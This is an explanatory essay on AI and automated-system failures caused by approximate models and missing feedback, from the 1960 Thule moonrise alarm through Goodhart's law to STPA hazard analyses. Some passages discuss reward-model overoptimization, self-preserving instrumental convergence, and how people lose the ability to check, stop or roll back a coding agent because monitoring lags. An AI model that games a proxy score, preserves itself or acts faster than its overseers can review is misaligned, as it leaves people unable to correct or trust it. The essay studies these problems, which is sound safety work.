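# How AI systems fail when they act on an approximate model of the world and nothing tells them they are wrong

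## The pattern of failure and the terms needed to describe it

Automated systems act on an internal model of their surroundings, which may be a set of rules, a map, a table of thresholds, or the numerical weights that a machine-learning program acquires in training. The model is always approximate. Usually its inaccuracies do no harm, or people notice the mistakes and fix them. But some failures occur because a system acts on a wrong model where mistakes have serious consequences, presents its conclusion as near certain, and gets no signal in time that the conclusion is false. These failures can happen without an attacker, a broken part, or a system that has aims of its own. The problem is older than modern AI, and one of the clearest early cases occurred at a radar station in 1960.

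### The Thule false alarm

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radar stations meant to give at least fifteen minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack. The first station, near Thule in Greenland, had been in service for only a few days when, on 5 October 1960, it reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's pulses back to earth. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith told the story to a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), and people have used it as a parable about computers ever since.

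A radar works out distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, by the Air Force historian Thomas Ray, gives the search radars at Thule an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles. An echo from that distance returns in about three hundredths of a second, but the moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported that they looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles on the screens. The probable reason is that the station kept sending pulses, so a very late echo arrived just after a later pulse and the equipment measured the delay from that pulse. Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), quoted in the blog post *SAGE* (2011), adds that the software counted repeated echoes from one object as sightings of many objects, so the supposed attack seemed to grow.

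The planners had considered false alarms, but apparently not ones caused by the moon. Ray records that in November 1957 the Air Force required the system to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The plans also included a second type of radar, a tracker, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending ceiling delayed it, and construction at Thule began only in October 1960.

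The display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest. Both MacKenzie and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, put the certainty of the warning at 99.9 percent; the two declassified histories of the alarm do not mention the figure. Accounts differ on how frightened people were. *Time* described a frantic reaction and bombers waiting on the runways. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, say only that NORAD and the Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false because the computers had predicted no points of impact. Their account is probably more accurate, although their study, like Ray's, came from the defence establishment, which had reasons to remember its response as calm. The officers also had information that radar could not provide. Smith mentions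 that international tension was fairly low, that the system was new, and that Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

Engineers soon found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. Then, Ray writes, satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms, and in July 1961 the engineers had to install another modification.

### Smith's argument about models

Smith was critiquing program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. He argued that such a proof would not have prevented the alarm, for reasons that apply well beyond missile radar.

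Designers begin with a model of the problem, and every model leaves things out. A program that controls a drug dose might represent the patient's weight, age and sex but omit the patient's taste in music. Smith does not count this as a defect, because anyone who tried to attend to everything could never act. But a system acts on the world itself, including whatever its model omits. The drug, for example, affects the whole patient. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, so they miss bicycles. Smith once saw a tractor still in the middle of an intersection when the cross-traffic got a green light, because the timing assumed faster vehicles.

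A proof of correctness does not close this gap. The programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program should achieve, and proves that any system obeying the program will satisfy it. In Smith's example, the specification for a factoring program is to take C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to specify that neither factor may be 1. Even with that fixed, the program could still answer −1 and −14. The proof shows that the program and the specification agree, but both rest on the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" rather than correctness. A proof of the Thule software would have given no reason to expect trouble with the moon, because the model behind both the program and its specification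 left out the moon.

Simulation has the same limit. Engineers build the simulated world from a model, so a simulation tests the program against that model but doesn't test whether the model matches the real world. If the simulated sky has no moon, the simulation will never show the moon causing a false alarm.

That leaves action itself as a source of correction. When an industrial robot reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt, its claws close on either the wheel or air, and a camera or force sensor can detect which. Smith says that to learn this way, an actor must be able to sense the result, assess what it has sensed, revise its model, and survive its minor mistakes. He doesn't develop this list, but it is useful because any one of the four conditions can be missing while the others are met. For example, a sensor may collect data that nobody interprets, or an operator may see the mistake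 but have no way to change the program.

In 1960 people met all four conditions for the system. They noticed the missing impact points, judged the alarm false and changed the equipment, and the mistake stayed minor because nobody had launched anything. Smith worried about proposals of his own day to have computers decide within seconds whether to launch. People would have no time to assess an alarm or revise the system, and a mistake could lead to a nuclear exchange. Nobody could test a national missile defence under real conditions before relying on it.

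### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepts much of this. He writes that almost everyone in software engineering already agrees that a proof does not guarantee that a program will do what people intend. He too finds the logical weak point in the requirements, where somebody has to turn intentions into a formal statement. But he rejects the claim that all systems are in this position.

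Ladkin's argument depends on what "model" means. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that shares some properties with the real aircraft, and one can reasonably doubt how closely the two match. On a realist view of mathematics, by contrast, the number five is a feature of a bowl of five oranges, and whoever states it describes the bowl directly. A program that calculates a mathematical function is about mathematics, so a proof can settle whether it does what its users want, apart from hardware faults. Even allowing for those faults, one can prove the weaker statement that either the result is right or the hardware has failed. Ladkin also denies that a description must distort because it leaves things out, since "My jacket is red" stays true if the speaker says nothing about the pockets.

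He also borrows an argument from Bishop Berkeley's philosophy of perception. If designers had access to the world only through models, they could never find out whether a model resembled anything. If they can find out, they have some direct access to the world, and in at least some cases they could describe it without a model.

Ladkin is right about the universal claim, and Smith half concedes it when he calls the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. The concession matters little for safety, because Ladkin himself names the drug dispenser and the missile warning system as cases in which nobody can establish precisely whether the system matches its users' intentions. His jacket example is also too easy, because a warning system has to draw a conclusion from its partial description. Something large had come over the horizon on 5 October, but the conclusion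 that it was a missile attack held only if nothing else large could do so. The model left out the moon, so a true description led to a false alarm. Access to the world did not prevent this omission, since the designers had seen the moon many times and still did not think of it when it mattered.

### Four conditions

Thule and Smith's argument suggest a pattern, which has four conditions:

1. The stakes are high: a wrong action does serious harm, or harm that nobody can undo.
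2. The system's model of the situation is approximate in some respect that matters to the action.
3. The output claims, or appears to have, more precision than the model can support.
4. No corrective feedback arrives in time to change what the system does.

An invented case shows how they work together. A clinic keeps vaccine in a cold room, where the controller reads one sensor next to the fan and uses the reading as the temperature of every vial. One evening a pallet blocks the airflow, and the far shelf warms to 12 °C while the display still shows 4.0 °C. The warm vaccine loses its strength but looks the same. The people who receive it do not fall ill that week, so the clinic discovers the problem only months later, during an outbreak.

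Changing any one of four details in this example would keep patients from going unprotected. If the room held lemonade, someone would just get a warm drink. If every shelf had its own sensor, the controller would detect the warm shelf and sound an alarm. If the display read "4 °C at the fan, far shelf unknown", a careful nurse would check the far shelf with a thermometer. If each vial had a label that darkened with heat, the first nurse to pick one up the next morning would throw out the shelf, and the clinic would lose only some stock.

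Removing one condition usually makes the failure mild or brief, though not always. An accurate display doesn't help if nobody reads it. Feedback comes too late if the first mistake is fatal. The harm from a minor mistake can also add up when a system repeats it a million times.

Thule met only three of the conditions. The stakes were extremely high, the model was incomplete, and the alarm was at its highest level. But contrary evidence reached people who had the time and authority to use it, so the incident went no further than a false alarm.

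The four conditions are a way to organize the discussion, not an established theory. They draw on several literatures, including the debate over program verification, the statistics of forecasting, safety engineering and experiments on machine learning. They cannot be used to calculate the probability of failure, and they are not sharply separate, since good feedback tends to improve the model over time.

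### What falls outside the pattern

A later false alarm in the American warning system is a clear example of a hardware fault. In June 1980, a NORAD computer sent out messages reporting 2 and then 200 missiles from Soviet submarines. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts that the computer had put 2s where routine messages carried zeros, an error the Pentagon traced to a failed 46-cent chip and a badly designed message format. The sensors showed nothing unusual. A new chip would have fixed the fault, whereas the alarm at Thule would have sounded even with every part working as its makers intended.

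An alert on 9 November 1979 is harder to classify. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test somehow fed the live warning displays. Smith, like the newspapers of the time, blamed an operator who had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls that a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise fault could not be reproduced. Whatever the cause, the case is close to the pattern because the displays showed a simulated attack as a real one. The feedback worked again, because other warning systems reported no launches.

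Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, classify the human role in a failure as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. The pattern covers accidental and negligent failures, which differ in whether somebody could reasonably have foreseen them. It excludes misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Thule is hard to classify as either accidental or negligent. Moonrise times are published, which suggests negligence under this schema, yet Smith refused to call the designers sloppy, because realistic models are so hard to build and even harder to check.

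A system might also do harm because it pursues a goal that its operators do not share. In principle, investigators can distinguish this from harm caused by a wrong model of the situation by correcting the model. If the model was at fault, the harmful behaviour stops, whereas a system with a contrary goal would continue, perhaps more effectively. In practice, investigators often cannot run this test cleanly, and both causes may contribute to the same incident.

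### Terms

The word "model" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A *model of the situation* is whatever a system uses to represent the part of the world it acts on. It can be learned weights, a rule, a map, or an instruction describing the system's setting, such as a test. An *AI model* is a trained system such as Claude or GPT.

Scott and Yampolskiy take their definition of *failure* from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A failure is an event in which a system does not do what people expect of it under stated conditions. An *error* is a lasting fault that may lead to a failure. At Thule, the error was in the design before the station opened, and the failure occurred when the moon rose. These expectations must be those of the people who rely on the system, because a program can meet its specification and still fail them.

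*Stated precision* is how exact or certain an output appears to be, with or without a number. Readers can assume a certainty that the output doesn't express. *human error & the infallible computer* (Rae, Lana and McCarty, 2024) discusses Smith's moon-rise in connection with the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. In it, McCarty recalls a Post Office manager who described "the computer" as infallible. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so about 90% of the claims that a calibrated system makes with 90% confidence are true. If level five had meant 99.9%, about one such alarm in a thousand should have been false, but all of them were, because no Soviet missile attack ever came.

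*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases people built or tested a system on and the cases it encounters in use. The world may change after the design is complete, as it did when satellites multiplied, or the designers may have missed something that was already there. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people optimize or check in place of what they want. The temperature beside the fan is a proxy for the condition of the vaccine, and A × B = C turned out to be a poor proxy for useful factors.

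*Corrective feedback* is information that reveals a mismatch between model and world, or between behaviour and intention, early enough to change what the system does. The outbreak in the cold-room example came too late to be corrective feedback. A *silent failure* produces no alarm, complaint or visible difference when it happens. The spoiled vaccine is an example. The Thule failure was not silent, because the alarm itself was the failure.

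*Misalignment*, in the broad sense, is any gap between what a system does and what those responsible for it intend, whether the cause is a wrong aim or a wrong picture of the situation. Many writers use the word only for wrong aims. One difficulty with the broad sense, which Smith saw, is that intentions pass through many people. The public wants peace, the president takes that to require a strong defence, and eventually a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The system can do exactly what the technician intended and still be far from what the public intended.

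## Theory: why choosing by an approximate model disappoints

High stakes and overstated precision do the most damage in combination, and a small calculation shows how much.

### Stakes and reliability

Suppose an action gains 1 unit when a system's conclusion is right and loses 1,000 units when it is wrong. If the chance of error is q, the expected value is (1 − q) − 1,000q, or 1 − 1,001q, so the action is worth taking only if q is below 1 in 1,001. A system with a claimed reliability of 99.99% appears to gain about 0.90 units per action, but if its true reliability is 99%, it loses about 9.01 units on average. Two accounts of the Thule alarm put the certainty of the warning at 99.9%. At exactly that reliability, the action would come close to breaking even, with an average loss of 0.001 units.

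A system that is right 99% of the time makes a hundred times as many mistakes as one that is right 99.99% of the time, though in everyday speech both are "almost certain" to be right. Telling them apart by testing takes many trials. The 99% system has about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred trials without a mistake. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,001, a tester would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake, and the trials would have to resemble the cases the system meets in use. If a mistake lost 10,000 units, the tester would need about 30,000 trials.

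Sometimes a claimed reliability is too high because the designers don't know better. But overestimation also arises whenever a system picks the best-looking of several options, even if its estimate of each one is unbiased.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the recommended option is worth less, on average, than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero.

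Let B be the option that is truly best and C the option with the highest estimate. By definition, C's estimate is at least as high as B's. B's estimate equals B's true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased. B's true value is at least as high as C's. So C's estimate is, on average, at least as high as C's true value, and it is strictly higher unless B has the highest estimate every time.

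The average disappointment grows with the number of options. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one estimate falls below x, the chance that all ten do is Φ(x) to the tenth power, which gives an average of about 1.54 for the highest estimate. Since the chosen option is worth 0, that is also the average disappointment. The highest estimate is positive in all but 1 case in 1,024. With three options, the case Smith and Winkler use, the average disappointment is 0.85. With thirty it is about 2, and with a thousand about 3.2. Considering more options therefore raises the highest estimate, on average, even if none of them is better.

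The curse is strongest when all the options have equal value. It weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest, because the analyst usually picks that option for good reason, but it weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. In 2007, Smith and Winkler published a correction that replaced a column of figures after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. The corrected figures show that a system can usually choose the right option and still overestimate its value. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the procedure picks the right option 73% of the time, but the correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. At two standard deviations, the procedure picks the right option 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

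*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) points out that this problem is closely related to overfitting in machine learning. Training searches a very large set of possible programs for one that makes few errors on the training examples. The chosen program's error is low partly because of luck with those examples, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones.

### The Bayesian correction and what it requires

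Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates. If the true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and the estimates have normal errors with variance σ², an estimate V becomes m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²). Since w is at most 1 and falls as σ² grows, the correction moves estimates toward the prior mean, and noisier estimates move a larger fraction of the way. In the ten-option example, the true values do not vary, so w is 0 and the estimate of 1.54 shrinks to the correct value of 0.

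This removes the curse because the corrected value is the average true value across all the cases that could have produced the analyst's estimates. That value remains correct whichever option the analyst chooses after seeing them.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share one prior, the correction lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Muehlhauser (2011) explained the correction to a general audience in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and a reader replied with an example. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. One label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, but the highest label among them reads 60, so a naive chooser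 takes that box and gets 45. Someone who expected such boxes to hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, would have shrunk the 60 to about 49 and taken the box with exactly 50.

Applying the correction requires knowing the typical value of the options, how much their true values vary, how large the errors are, and whether the errors are correlated. A system that overstates its precision underestimates the size of the errors. Suppose there are ten options, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. With correct settings, the system predicts a value of about 1.09 for its choice and gets 1.09 on average. If it instead assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, w is 0.99 instead of 0.5. The system picks the same option but predicts about 2.15, almost twice what it gets.

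*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies randomized comparisons known as A/B tests, where shrinkage removes the bias on average if the prior is right. The paper's 2025 version warns that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. Another of Muehlhauser's readers objected that the correction only produces new estimates, which might suffer from the same problem. That happens only if the prior or the error sizes are wrong, in which case some of the problem returns and the estimates themselves may not reveal the mistake.

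A simpler remedy is to measure the chosen option again, which requires no prior. The new, independent estimate is unbiased because the option was not chosen for scoring well on it.

### Four ways that optimizing a proxy fails

In the optimizer's curse, the estimates scatter around the truth. A proxy can also differ from the truth systematically, and then more data of the same kind will not help. Both problems go by the name Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

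*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. Four need only a single decision-maker with an imperfect model, while others need an adversary who exploits the measure.

The *regressional* failure comes from noise. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error, then selecting for high M selects partly for G and partly for the error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a team that drafts on height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggested. The optimizer's curse is this failure with M as the estimate and G as the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Goodhart's original remark does not seem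 to be about this failure, and that including it makes the definition very broad. The objection has some force, because in the simple case of normal noise the taller players are still better on average, even if they are less good than the team hoped.

In *extremal model insufficiency*, the model fits the observed cases well but leaves out something that matters beyond them. Suppose x sacks of fertilizer add 10x − x² bushels to a field's harvest, and a farmer has only tried amounts between 0 and 1 sack. A straight line of about 9 bushels per sack fits those trials to within 0.2 bushels. A planning program that relies on the line will recommend as much fertilizer as the budget allows. At 10 sacks, the line predicts about 90 extra bushels, but the true gain is zero. The farmer's records contained no noise. The x² term was too small to notice in the range the farmer had tried, and maximizing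 the prediction pushed the recommendation outside that range.

In *extremal regime change*, by contrast, the relationship itself changes in the extreme region, so even a perfect fit to the ordinary cases would not reveal the change. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, than it does near the ground. Someone who learned the rule from measurements on masts and used it to find the windiest altitude could choose one above the layer, where the rule no longer holds. The radar at Thule had a similar fault, since its distance measurements failed for very late echoes, but there the extreme case, an echo from the moon, arose without an optimizer searching for it.

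The *causal* failure occurs when acting on the model changes the relationship that the model describes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a company uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. The model may be accurate when the company chooses the sites, but many windmills in one area slow the wind, and the model no longer applies. Intervening on a symptom of success has a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measures how optimizing a learned score affects the quality of a language model's answers, uses length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but a program that learns to write long answers will not make them more informative.

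The Bayesian correction handles regressional failure well. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. A prior would have helped the farmer only if it gave some weight to curves that bend, and a planner who thought of that would probably have run a trial with 5 sacks.

### How far Conant and Ashby's theorem goes

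In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) argues that failures of these four kinds are inevitable because any intelligence, human or machine, has to simplify. He cites a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". From the contrapositive, Manheim concludes that any attempt to control a system more complex than the model will be imperfect.

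The theorem is weaker than the summary. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to the states of a system, and they count regulation as good when it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. The "model" is only this assignment of responses to states, and it can assign the same response to many states.

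So a regulator can be much simpler than the system it controls. If a boiler has four states, two that need the valve open and two that need it closed, a controller that can only tell one pair from the other controls the boiler perfectly. It fails only if it treats two states that need different responses as the same, as the warning system at Thule did with a missile attack and a moonrise. The true contrapositive is only that a regulator that sometimes responds differently to the same state cannot be the simplest of the best regulators. It implies nothing about models that are merely less complex than the world.

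An example in Manheim's own paper counts against his inference, because complexity alone did not prevent nearly perfect play. By his count, two-player Texas Hold'em poker has about 2.8 trillion card combinations before any betting, yet he notes that the limit version, which restricts the size of bets, is now "essentially weakly solved".

Poker has fixed rules that the programmers knew, but Manheim also gives two reasons to expect failure that don't depend on the theorem. A model learned from observations is more likely to be wrong far from those observations, and the harder someone optimizes a system, the more the system changes. These reasons make failure likely, but not certain, in complicated and changing surroundings, and they don't show how bad it will be.

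### The shape of the error's tail

The size of the disappointment depends partly on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this using the same equation as before, M = G + error, and assume at first that the error is independent of G. They keep only the options with M above a threshold and model stronger optimization by raising that threshold. They then examine how the average G of the remaining options changes.

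The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. It falls very fast if the error has a light-tailed distribution, such as a normal or exponential. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, it falls slowly enough that enormous errors occasionally occur.

Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that an option picked at random has an average G of 0.50, and suppose the error averages 0.1. With an exponential error or a power-law error (a density proportional to x to the power −3.5), the average G of the selected options comes out as follows:

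| Threshold on M | Average G, exponential error | Average G, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

An option with G = 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass a threshold of 2, and an option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 2. Under the exponential distribution, the option with G = 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to pass, and this ratio stays the same at every higher threshold. Further optimization neither helps nor harms, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a *weak* Goodhart's law. Under the power law, the option with G = 1 is only 5.7 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 2, and 1.03 times as likely at 100. At a threshold of 100, options pass because of huge errors, and G hardly matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a *strong* Goodhart's law when further optimization makes the goal worse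 like this.

If the goal also has a tail, the result depends on how that tail compares with the error's. When the goal and the error are both normal, G keeps rising with M without limit, although among the top options M gradually stops indicating which have the higher G. When both follow power laws and the error's tail is thinner, M remains an excellent guide to G. Even when the error's tail is much thicker, G may not decline until selection is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it declines only after selection reaches about one option in four million.

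"Harm" in the right-hand column means losing some or all of the gains that milder optimization would have kept. When the error is independent of G, a higher G always makes an option at least as likely to pass the threshold, so the selected options are never worse on average than options picked at random.

Results fall below that level only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of G, but has a thicker tail where G is worse. Selecting for high M then favors very bad values of G, and the average G falls without limit as selection gets stricter. They also simulate a more realistic case, in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever it has shown. The measure used to choose among programs underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the measure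 has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the candidate it ranks first scores 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, and the numbers depend on settings they chose. It does show that a high overall correlation guarantees little about the candidate that the measure ranks first.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption more systematically. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimizing M still raises G without limit, however the two depend on each other. They call this case *benign*. In their other example, large errors occur with small values of G, and the smallest possible error is 1. An option picked at random has an average G of 1, but among options where M exceeds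 a high threshold m, the average falls to roughly 1/m to the power b − 1, where a larger b means the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5. The lighter tail therefore does more damage, which is the reverse of what happens with independent errors. Although this is a single constructed example, it shows that judging whether a proxy is safe requires knowing whether the large errors occur in the bad cases, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

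### The argument for a limit on optimization

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because the network can represent only some functions, the training data are finite, and the search stops before it finds the best solution. Nobody can write down everything the developers want as a formula, so the objective is itself only a proxy, and there is always a gap between what training rewards and what people intend. Maier and colleagues hold that under strong optimization such a gap plausibly leads to a strong Goodhart's law by default, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They conclude that developers should stop training early or restrict the capacity of their models.

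The three sources of training error make it hard to dispute that a gap exists, but they do not show that it is large or that it grows in a dangerous direction. Much of the argument depends on the step from a gap to a strong Goodhart's law. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the tail results hold only for specific families of distributions. They still consider the bad case more likely, because human preferences have many aspects that the proxy leaves unconstrained, and the gap can grow along any of them. That suspicion is reasonable, but not knowing the shape of the tail is no evidence that it is heavy, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's example suggests that the tail may be the wrong thing to look at.

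The theorems are also hard to apply to training for a technical reason. In Maier and colleagues' formal treatment, stronger optimization means keeping a smaller top fraction of AI models by score, so only the ranking matters. Replacing every score with its logarithm would keep the same AI models but could turn a heavy tail into a light one. The theorems avoid this problem by writing the proxy as the goal plus an error and assuming particular distributions for both, which fixes the scale, but nobody has shown that the scores and goals in real training follow such distributions. Maier and colleagues offer a score that, for the usual kinds of loss, cannot exceed 1. With such a score, the gap can be very large only where the goal itself has a terrible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar observation and add that their theorems probably do not apply there, since the goal and the gap would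 not be independent. The result then depends on whether terrible AI models are common among the high scorers, which the mathematics does not determine.

Maier and colleagues also predict an irreversible loss of control. They acknowledge that this prediction also depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and they cite critics who dispute it. Instrumental convergence concerns systems that pursue their own aims, so it does not apply to failures caused only by a wrong model of the situation.

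Even if every premise behind the recommended limit is true, developers who cannot locate the turning point in advance cannot tell whether a given limit is safely below it. Stopping early also leaves the system with more of the ordinary errors that training would have removed. A cautious developer might accept this drawback where a mistake would be irreversible, and the stakes calculation gives some support for doing so. Elsewhere, it seems more promising to look for the turning point during optimization. People who cannot write down a goal can often still recognize a result that falls short of it, provided that they see it in time and can act on it.

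## Theory: what corrective feedback must do, and how it goes missing

Safety engineers have a theory of how people and machines come to act on a wrong model and why nothing corrects them. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argued that new technology was changing the causes of accidents and that engineers needed an explanation based on systems theory. Leveson's account, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control, whereas engineers use traditional methods to find the part that broke. Under STAMP, an accident can happen even when every part works as its makers intended.

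### One control loop and where it breaks

STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, acts on some process. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its current picture of that process. Actuators such as valves carry out the actions, sensors measure the effects, and the measurements update the process model. If the measurements don't keep the model accurate, the controller may choose an action that suits the situation in its model but not the real one.

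*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies this to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets, and the procedure required them to warm the reactor with ethylbenzene.

The process model was wrong before they began. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The two did react, creating hotspots that the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect. The displays also didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. Alarms sounded, but the operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart.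 Then an automatic device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare (the plant's exhaust gas system). This trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

Leveson points out that the protective devices all worked as designed. An investigator who looked only for failures would find that the operators had turned up the heat on an overheating reactor, but their action made sense given what they believed and could see. They lacked the first of Smith's four requirements for learning from action because they could not sense the hotspots that would have shown them their mistake.

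### Hazard analyses of AI systems

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same loops to look for accidents before they happen. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops and ask, for each control action, whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead a controller to make one of these mistakes. In the clinic vaccine example, the loss is unprotected patients and the hazard is vaccine above its safe temperature. The dangerous control action is to leave the cooling unchanged while the far shelf warms. One scenario that would lead to this is a pallet blocking the airflow when the only sensor is beside the fan.

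STPA suits AI systems partly because the people affected can decide what counts as a loss. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, includes losses of fairness and reputation. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model helps to write hazard analyses. The hazards the paper found include a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a call to the language model that nobody logs, so an engineer cannot trace a bad conclusion back to it.

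Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examine a company whose engineers use an AI agent to write and change code. They ask how people might lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. One dangerous control action is the safety team shutting the agent down only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognized the problem but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

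Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they read companies' published safety policies as if they were design documents and looked for gaps. They found that the policies name someone who can expand the use of an AI model but nobody who can cut it back. In the second, they looked for harm that builds up from ordinary variation when nothing has failed. They highlighted the day a company switches to a new AI model, when the agent's behaviour changes suddenly but the monitoring still has the settings that suited the old model.

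None of this shows that any company has these problems, because Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer from public documents and had no operating data. They also say that other analysts might have drawn different loops, and that language models proposed some of the scenarios. Developers can use the results as a list of things to check, but the study doesn't estimate how often feedback fails. There is also little evidence that STPA finds more than older methods, since Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist.

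### Five ways that feedback goes missing

These examples suggest five ways feedback can go missing: nobody collects it, it arrives too late, the system's own decision hides the outcome, the decision changes the outcome, or whoever receives the feedback ignores it. Collecting more data of the same kind, the usual remedy in machine learning, does little for any of these.

At Moerdijk, nobody measured the temperatures of the hotspots. Extra sensors would have done this, but designers put sensors where they expect trouble, and these designers thought the reaction was impossible. For the same reason, nobody saw a need to retest the catalyst. When people have a wrong model of a situation, they often use it to decide what to measure, and then the measurements can't show them that the model is wrong.

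Whether feedback comes too late depends on how fast the system acts as well as how fast the feedback arrives. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their coding agents' work after a session ends. A warning may therefore reach the engineers after they have merged the code. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough. That would be quick for a person who makes three changes a day, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time.

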